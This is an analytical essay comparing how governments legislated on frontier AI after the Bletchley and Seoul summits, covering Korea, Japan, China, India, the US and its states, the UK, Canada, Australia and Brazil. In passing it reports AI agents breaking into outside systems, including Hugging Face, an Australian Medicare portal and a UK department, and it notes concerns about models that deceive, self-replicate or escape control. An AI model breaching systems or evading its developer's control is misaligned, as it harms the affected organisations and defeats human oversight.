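Korean lawmakers began introducing AI bills in 2020. A committee panel approved a combined version in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, but the bill lapsed when the assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, a week after the Seoul summit. Members of the next assembly introduced new bills within weeks.

South Korea was thus going to pass some kind of AI law even without a summit. The compute threshold is more likely to be an effect of the declarations, because it seems to have entered only with the later bills. But it also came after the EU had written a compute threshold into its Act, which Korean legislators studied closely. South Korea would have passed much the same article whether it was copying the EU or keeping its word at Seoul, so the article itself doesn't show which it was doing.

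The law has survived a change of president. The assembly passed it twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government had hosted the summit. His successor from the rival party, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025 and let the law start on schedule, although companies had asked for a delay. This was a weak test of the law's support, because both parties had voted for it and the grace period on fines gave the companies much of what they wanted.

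### Japan

Japan signed every summit text and led the G7's Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Bletchley summit opened. At the time, Japan had no general AI law and its ministries relied on guidelines, so any later law is easier to connect with the summits than the European or Korean laws are.

For a few months Japan seemed to be heading for a binding law on frontier AI. In February 2024 a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an outline under which the government would designate developers of the largest models. These developers would have to test their models for dangerous abilities, including through outside experts, share information about risks and report to the state, or face penalties. The working group was reacting both to the technology and to other governments' actions, and its outline was much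 closer to the Bletchley text than the law Japan eventually passed.

The government then asked an expert panel to study the question, and it favoured relying on existing laws and voluntary measures. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI promotion law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The law set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, and the cabinet adopted a basic plan that December. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's policies. Officials can collect information, look into cases where AI has violated people's rights, and give guidance and advice.

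A company that ignores all this faces no fine, and the law sets no threshold that singles out frontier models. Its examples of harm are crime, leaks of personal information and breaches of copyright. Japanese companies often follow official guidance to protect their relationship with a ministry, so cooperation may work better in Japan than elsewhere. But most of the frontier models that people use in Japan come from American companies, which have less reason to protect such a relationship.

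Of the five cases, Japan's is the strongest evidence against the idea that signing summit statements constrains governments. Japan passed its law after three endorsements, two of them on severe risk, yet the law was softer than the outline the ruling party already had. The endorsements may have encouraged the working group to write its proposal, but they were not enough to get it through government.

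### China

China's binding rules on generative AI, the Cyberspace Administration's Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023, about eleven weeks before the first summit, at Bletchley.

Under these rules, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, a company must register a model with regulators and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. It must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and fines come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. The Measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

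China's system is stricter than the European one in one respect, because a Chinese regulator can keep a model off the market before anyone uses it. But officials use this power mainly to check content. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) translates requirements issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The committee listed incitement to subvert state power and harm to the nation's image among the main risks. It required services to suspend any user who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

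Under the same TC260 document, providers were to be cautious about models able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". Zhang and colleagues, who treat the document as a draft, note that it also mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons. The national standard that TC260 issued in April 2025 covers 31 risks, grouped under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding tests for catastrophic risk to the standard, which implies that the early warning about long-term risks did not become part of the assessment that a model has to pass.

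Chinese officials have written about catastrophic risk at greater length in non-binding documents than in binding rules. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, four months after China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and updated it a year later. The framework's risks include the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control, both of which the Seoul ministers had also described. In this case, outsiders could infer almost nothing about the government's stated view from the missing signature, contrary to the signalling argument.

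China has also begun to treat AI as a possible source of emergencies. In February 2025 its leadership listed AI security incidents in the National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That April, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They may be right, but they are also arguing for new rules, and one entry in a long list could equally refer to large data leaks or a wave of fake news.

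Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess models for safety before release. According to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of any risk evaluation.

A binding duty on frontier developers would need either a change to the registration rules or a new law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the national legislature had not passed one when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in June 2026. Legislators did amend the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, adding language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but the amendment assigns that work to the state and places no specific duty on frontier developers. The shorter route would be for regulators to make registration depend on tests for dangerous capabilities,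 as the paper recommends. The registration system already exists, and a government that can require models to uphold socialist values could also require developers to test whether their models help people make weapons.

Chinese regulators can move fast when they see a concrete threat. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw, which can take actions on a user's computer, spread through Chinese companies and local governments. Within weeks central authorities restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. Official bodies warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core business data. Although the episode was far from a catastrophe, it suggests that China lacks a frontier duty more because of its priorities than because regulators lack power over companies.

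### India

In April 2023, before India attended the Bletchley summit, its IT ministry told Parliament that it was not considering legislation to regulate the growth of AI. That year ministers discussed a Digital India Act that would have replaced the country's main internet law and might have covered high-risk AI, but they never introduced a bill.

India came closest to controlling the release of AI models in March 2024. After Google's Gemini angered officials with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, the IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. The advisory's legal force was doubtful, and it covered unlawful content, bias and threats to elections, not the frontier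 risks in the declaration India had signed four months earlier.

India's IT ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit. The guidelines state that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, because existing laws on information technology, data protection and crime could deal with many of the risks. "Innovation over restraint" is one of their seven guiding principles. They list loss of control and threats to national security among the risks, and propose a database of AI incidents, a governance group from several ministries, and a role for the country's safety institute. They impose no duties on developers of frontier models and set no thresholds or penalties.

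This is consistent with what India signed and with its position in the industry. India has a huge number of AI users but few companies near the frontier, so an Indian law on frontier AI would fall mostly on American firms whose services and investment the government wants. The EU faced a similar choice and regulated anyway, but foreign developers cannot easily give up the European market, and the EU had years of practice in regulating them.

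India has legislated quickly on a different problem, AI-generated content. In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, the government amended its internet rules to require platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video and to remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection from liability for what its users post.

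## The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia after they signed

In the autumn of 2024, the national governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia each had either a binding rule for developers of advanced AI or a plan for one. All four had signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Two years later, none has a national law on frontier AI. All four remained signatories throughout, so signing can't explain why their policies changed. More likely explanations are the party in power, the interests of the AI industry, and incidents in which AI systems caused harm.

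### The American executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence, to make companies report on their largest models. The requirement started at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the threshold South Korea later chose. Developers did not need permission to release a model, but they had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the model against theft, and what their safety tests had found, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

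No other government at Bletchley had a rule aimed as directly at frontier developers as the US executive order. But officials must have drafted the order before the summit, as they did the plans for the American safety institute, so signing the declaration did not cause the order.

The Republican Party promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finalized it. The platform and opinion polls gave a fair basis for forecasting the repeal, whereas the Bletchley signature would have suggested that the order would survive.

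Three days later Trump signed his own order, making it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His officials published an AI Action Plan that July with more than 90 proposals, most of them for building data centres faster, removing rules and selling American AI abroad. They also proposed that the government test frontier models for national security risks, fund research on controlling AI systems, and require laboratories receiving federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. So the new administration still thought that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but it no longer wanted to put a legal duty on the companies that make the models.

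### Washington against the states

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it found too burdensome.

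The White House also opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah, a state that Trump's own party controls. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who used to work at Google, introduced the bill for 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it covered developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill cleared a committee of the state House without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

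Republican voters do not seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, its author. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote and intends to bring the bill back in the next session. This was one primary in one state, and Fiefia was also known for a law on social media data, so the result proves little. But it does not support the idea that his party's voters wanted the White House to intervene.

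### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed frontier AI laws despite this pressure: California, New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. No state government was invited to sign a summit declaration, and none had made a commitment on AI risk to a foreign government.

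In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a company whose model caused a disaster. Much of the industry lobbied against the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed a lighter law, SB 53.

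Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

California's legislators also defined how much harm counts as catastrophic, which the Bletchley signatories had left open. They set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The list resembles the Seoul ministers' examples of severe risk.

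New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Fiefia's bill in Utah had the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. States were evidently copying one another, much as Simmons found that governments followed their neighbours on currency rules.

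Party control explains part of this pattern, since Democrats held the governorship and both houses of the legislature in all three states. Industry location explains it less well. California had the most reason to fear driving developers away, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, yet it legislated first. The companies did influence the content of the legislation. They helped to defeat the bill that would have exposed them to lawsuits over a disaster, and Anthropic publicly supported the one that mainly made companies publish and follow their own plans. This shift to a less demanding bill fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that high compliance can reflect undemanding commitments.

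Whether California's law changes what companies do depends on how the state enforces it. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

These state laws give American developers binding duties on catastrophic risk. A researcher who counts laws could therefore record the United States as a signatory that followed through, even though the national government that signed at Bletchley repealed its own rule and has tried to stop the states from making theirs.

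### Export controls, an accord and an election

The Trump administration became more willing to intervene in 2026, but without new legislation. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. Two legal scholars they cite, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. Companies subject to it can't look up what they must do to avoid another order.

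In a September post quoted by the Associated Press, Trump wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By the end of the month he had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

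By mid-October the White House and some of the leading companies had also made a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a voluntary document that charts a path towards self-regulation. It may be a fuller text of the September accord or a separate agreement. Either way, the companies have only made promises, whereas the 2023 order required them to report, and a future president could drop the commitment as easily as Trump dropped the order.

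On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That category covers higher electricity bills as well as rogue models, so the poll is little guide to voters' views on catastrophic risk in particular.

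The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a bargain the two parties have been discussing since at least June, when a bipartisan pair of House members released a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* summarised the draft, which would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks and, in return, barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. More than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing the three-year ban. As Broadband Breakfast explains, the FRONTIER Act would likewise bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which make up most of what California requires.

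Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that she wants audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Democrats could pass such a bill in the House alone, but they would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

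### The British bill that did not come

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit, said a week beforehand that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and his government kept to that view. The Labour Party, then in opposition, went further. Its 2024 manifesto, quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By the standards of signalling theory, this was a much better promise than the one at Bletchley, because it specified who would be regulated and that the rules would bind them, and because Labour made it to voters who could punish the party for breaking it.

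Labour won the UK election in July 2024, and the King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's programme, included an intention to legislate on the most powerful models but no bill. In early 2025 British newspapers reported that ministers were holding back partly to align with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would not arrive for at least another year. Ministers had also planned to make companies submit models for testing before release, but the Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that this plan had lapsed.

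Labour suffered no obvious political damage from this, since few voters were following an AI bill. Ritchie argued in the summer of 2026 that keeping the promise would be good politics as well as good policy. He conceded that the case in 2024 had rested on what future models might do. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and the chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event.

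Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. Shortly beforehand, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, expected his challenge to be balancing domestic priorities against growing geopolitical tensions. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, Burnham told MPs in November that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet but was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

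Pressure on Burnham grew in September. More than 70 MPs and peers asked him to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported the government's reply that a ban was not the right approach. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the British safety institute, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes Burnham answering questions about it in the Commons. Britain had no law that let it demand to see the model.

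Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still defending the absence of a bill at Labour's conference that autumn. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer whom Breese (2026) interviewed for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* thought he was overstating English law, under which a developer that trains on unlicensed material mostly risks a civil suit from the owners. The argument is also weak because a model trained in California can attack a British ministry or help a British terrorist, whether or not anyone could lawfully build it in Britain.

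### The October clause

Narayan changed his tone within days. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said at Imperial College London on 12 October, after a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems. He announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

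In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, criticised the plans for containing no new powers, no timetable and no obligations on AI developers. She added that a duty to report incidents might fall only on the victims, such as hospitals and energy companies.

A week later the government tabled an amendment that addressed part of her criticism. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* how the new clause would apply to a frontier developer. The bill regulates essential services and their critical suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, ministers could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier, wherever it is based. Officials could then inspect the developer, test its systems, order it to test its models, and penalise it if it refused.

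This would be the first British power to compel a frontier developer to do anything about the safety of its models. But it depends on a link to essential services, so it might not cover a dangerous model that no such service uses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that consultation with industry and secondary legislation are to follow, so ministers have yet to settle what developers must do. On 30 November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

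Smith opposes the clause, partly because ministers introduced it so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it. That is a fair complaint about a power this wide. She also argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and so should not slow their arrival. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

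These figures support her case less than she suggests. Britain had no frontier law when companies held back that 7%, so other rules or commercial reasons must account for it. The EU had a frontier law and stricter data and competition rules, but its figure was only four percentage points higher. If Britain copied the European frontier duties, the extra delay would probably be smaller than that.

### Burnham's statement of 30 November

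Events in November moved AI to the top of the prime minister's agenda. The Cyprus Mail reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had warned that Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Then a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham about AI companies using AI to build their next models.

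*Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes the letter at length. The institute's leaders saw "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. The prime minister read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Parliament's select committees, and then published it.

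He told the committee that the attack on the department had used AI tools, and that AI-assisted attacks reported in November alone outnumbered those of the previous six months combined. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. He called on other governments to agree on what he called a Manchester Compact, to be ready for the leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the four "guardrails" he proposed:

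- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Some of this repeats the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries had signed three years earlier and which called for more transparency from developers and better ways of testing models. Quick incident reports and independent checks are more specific, and Burnham told the committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). But he did not say the compact would be binding, so the proposal alone does not show that Britain would accept a treaty.

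Burnham supported the plan with money and staff. The AI Security Institute will publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and other countries can use its expertise. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence. Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had recommended similar principles two weeks earlier, asked whether the companies would cooperate, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about Anthropic's safety work. Burnham replied that people inside the leading laboratories had told him that governments needed to intervene.

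In September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for a comprehensive AI law. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing regulators. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), a short article in Business Quarter, a small business magazine, reported on 2 December that Burnham wanted common international principles before a dedicated AI law, and that there was no timetable for the law. He accepted that the cyber bill did not fully deal with AI, and that governments might have to start on safeguards before the Manchester summit.

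### Should agreement abroad come before a law at home?

Burnham's order of priorities has some logic. Nearly all frontier models come from companies based in America or China, and a British law can do little about what a laboratory in San Francisco does before it releases a model. If AI systems begin to build their successors, much of the danger will arise before release. Developers that operate in many countries would also rather meet one set of rules than twenty. Britain also takes a risk by acting alone, because Washington can cut off its access to models. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from examining models such as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the British institute had only just resumed that work.

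Game theory also offers some support, since governments in the prisoner's dilemma that Farrell and Rabin describe should negotiate an enforceable agreement before they limit their own companies.

But the argument applies to rules that put a country at a disadvantage if it adopts them alone, such as a limit on how fast companies may develop AI, and not to a duty to report incidents or admit inspectors. California imposed reporting duties by itself, and its AI companies did not leave. South Korea and the EU also acted without waiting for other countries. Britain would lose little by adopting rules that OpenAI and Anthropic already follow elsewhere.

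The timetable is another problem. The G20 works by consensus, so it can move only as fast as its most reluctant member allows, and the American president had dismissed guardrails two months before Burnham proposed some. At best, leaders will agree on the compact in November 2027, and a British bill that starts after that would probably not take effect before 2028 or 2029. The institute's letter warned that progress "could now move extremely quickly". If Burnham takes that warning seriously, he cannot be comfortable waiting until 2029 for a law.

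Waiting also weakens Britain's bargaining position. Other governments will ask whether Britain has accepted what it asks of them, and so far it has not. A law requiring independent checks on frontier developers would be what Fearon calls a costly signal, because ministers would have to defend it against the companies and perhaps against the US government. It would also give the Manchester Compact a working example. The Montreal Protocol had several, since the United States and a few other countries had restricted CFCs in spray cans years before governments agreed on the treaty.

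It would be better to pass duties on testing, access and incident reports now and negotiate limits on development with other countries. The October clause already takes Britain part of the way, which suggests that ministers do not fully believe international agreement must come first. If the government uses the clause soon after the bill passes, "international agreement first" will have mostly referred to a larger law that nobody has drafted. If it leaves the clause unused until Manchester, Labour will have gone more than three years without keeping a specific promise, and the compact will look like the latest reason for delay.

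### Canada

Canada was the first of the four to have a bill. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have put duties on companies that supply "high-impact" AI systems, with large fines for the worst offences. In early October 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said he would add separate duties for general-purpose models. This was a month before Bletchley, so Canada's signature matched a policy it already had.

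Critics complained that the government had left most of the important definitions for later and consulted too few people. The bill spent well over a year in committee and died without being voted down when Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025.

The Liberals, who had written Canada's AI bill, won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced it, but they abandoned it. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Trump had repealed the American order five months earlier.

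Since then Carney's government has relied on promises. It launched a national strategy called "AI for All" in June 2026, and Solomon reached a voluntary agreement with AI companies on noise and pollution from data centres. In November Canada signed another non-binding declaration on AI safety. Shortly before the autumn budget Carney announced an investment of C$1.6 billion in Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models, according to Global News. The investment gives the government a direct interest in Cohere's success, although Cohere's models are smaller than the ones frontier laws usually target.

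Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the November declaration but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He said anyone who wanted to know how well voluntary standards worked should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI later disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months before the shooting without telling the police.

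The shooting was clearly connected to an AI company's decisions, but it did not lead to the bill's revival. This may be because the obvious remedy is a rule about when companies must alert the police, which has little to do with biological weapons or loss of control.

### Australia

Australia's Labor government came close to legislating in September 2024, when the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to test their models, manage risks throughout a system's life, keep records and allow for human oversight. Husic also wanted to apply the guardrails to the most capable general-purpose models, arguing that nobody could foresee all their possible uses, which is similar to the reasoning at Bletchley. He consulted on three ways to introduce the guardrails, the most ambitious of which was a single AI act for the whole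 economy.

Labor won the May 2025 election with a larger majority and already had a proposal for the guardrails. But Husic lost his place in the Cabinet, and his successor, Tim Ayres, was less attached to them. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws left any gaps, because it worried that new rules would hold back investment and growth. The government agreed in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied on existing laws and regulators and on the new safety institute.

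In Australia, the minister and the weight the government gave to the economic case changed, while the governing party and the summit endorsement stayed the same. The decision came about four months after the Commission's advice, so the advice is a better predictor of it than anything Australia signed.

In 2026 an AI agent from an American company breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Breese lists this among several attacks on government bodies, including others in the United States and Canada. The guardrails might have addressed this kind of event, since Husic had wanted developers to test their models and monitor them after release. But it is doubtful that Australian rules could have prevented the breach, because the developer was abroad and probably did not intend the agent to access Medicare.

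The breach had not led to an Australian frontier law by the start of December, but two or three months is too short a time to expect one. The incident has had a clearer effect on British policy. Narayan used it in his October speech, warning that a similar attack on the UK was "likely, if not inevitable", and the government tabled its clause a week later.

### Party, industry and incidents

The table sets out the main national decisions in the four countries. It leaves out the American states.

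| Decision | Had the party in power changed since the earlier policy? | AI incident or alarm in the months before |
|---|---|---|
| US repeals the reporting duty, January 2025 | yes | none |
| UK postpones its frontier bill, 2025 | no | none |
| Canada gives up its AI bill, 2025 | no | none |
| Australia drops its guardrails, December 2025 | no | none |
| US restricts Anthropic's models, June 2026 | no | Mythos finds thousands of security flaws |
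| US signs an accord with AI companies, September 2026 | no | OpenAI's agents break into the AI company Hugging Face |
| UK tables its clause on AI developers, October 2026 | no | the same attack, and the breach in Australia |
| UK proposes the Manchester Compact, November 2026 | no | the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and the institute's letter |

Party is the best predictor of AI policy only in the United States, where Republicans and Democrats had openly disagreed about Biden's executive order on AI before the 2024 election. Labour in Britain, the Liberals in Canada and Labor in Australia are all centre-left parties, and each abandoned or postponed its own plans. A forecast based on party would have wrongly predicted frontier AI laws in all three countries.

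Incidents predicted policy better than the summit endorsements did. All four retreats from control came before the serious incidents of 2026, and all four moves towards it came after them. But incidents were so frequent that year that almost any decision would have followed one, and a cause is easy to find in hindsight. Canada and Australia also had incidents and have not passed binding rules. Incidents seem to predict that a government will act quickly with the powers it already has. Of the four moves in 2026, only the British clause would create a lasting legal duty, and the export controls ended within weeks.

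Industry's influence is harder to judge, because ministers everywhere talk about growth. It probably mattered most in 2025, when the British, Canadian and Australian governments all concluded that strict rules would cost them investment. The United States had already repealed its own rule, and British ministers were reportedly watching the United States when they delayed regulation. An American election may have done more to shape British, Canadian and Australian AI policy than any declaration those governments signed. The American example can't fully explain Australia's position, however, because the Productivity Commission's objections were largely domestic.

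If American policy does have this influence, it could also encourage regulation. A federal frontier AI law would remove the fear of being stricter than the United States, which has been the other three governments' most respectable reason for inaction. The fate of the FRONTIER Act in the new Congress may be a better predictor of the next Canadian or Australian bill than either country's record at summits.

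## Signatories compared with states that did not sign

The lack of a national frontier law in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia proves little without a baseline. If 10% of signatories pass frontier laws and only 1% of similar states outside the summits do, a signature is a useful predictor even though most signatories pass no such law. If the two rates are equal, it has no predictive value, however high they are. The comparison states also have to resemble the signatories in wealth, administrative capacity and involvement in AI, because a comparison of Britain with Tuvalu, for example, would mostly reflect the size of Britain's civil service.

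### Brazil and thirteen other signatories

Fourteen of the 28 Bletchley countries are neither in the EU nor among the larger cases such as Japan and India. Brazil has the best-documented record of these. Its framework bill on AI, PL 2338/2023, reached the Senate six months before the Bletchley summit, so the declaration can't have inspired it. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received it the following March.

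The bill has stayed in the Chamber of Deputies since. In July 2026, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that Congress had put off the vote until after that year's elections. Deputies had attached 37 related proposals to the bill by 1 October, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reported that on 5 November the deputy drafting the committee's opinion had still not filed it, and no vote had been scheduled. If the Chamber changes anything, the bill goes back to the Senate. Most of the bill would take effect 730 days after publication, so Brazil will not have these rules in force before the end of 2028.

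The Senate's text includes some duties for general-purpose systems that pose "systemic risk", a term it shares with the EU's AI Act, but it is mainly a law about uses of AI, people's rights and copyright. A rival bill from February 2026 would focus even more on uses. Diniz and Redondo (2026), in *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro*, describe it as concentrating on sectors where a mistake could lead to the loss of lives, rights or essential services. They also cite OpenAI figures that rank Brazil third in ChatGPT use, after the United States and India. Brazil's legislators, like India's, would be regulating mostly foreign models.

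The other thirteen are Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. In the first two years after Bletchley, several of them preferred guidance and plans to binding rules. Singapore issued voluntary frameworks and testing tools. Israel decided in December 2023 to leave AI to its existing sector regulators. Ukraine published a roadmap with voluntary measures first and a law modelled on the EU's later, and Kenya adopted a national strategy. Chile's government, however, sent Congress a bill with risk tiers in May 2024, and the Swiss government decided in February 2025 to adapt its existing laws and prepare a draft by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether any of the thirteen has since passed a law on frontier AI.

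### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Taiwan

Three governments that signed neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul Ministerial Statement brought general AI laws into force within seven weeks of each other in early 2026.

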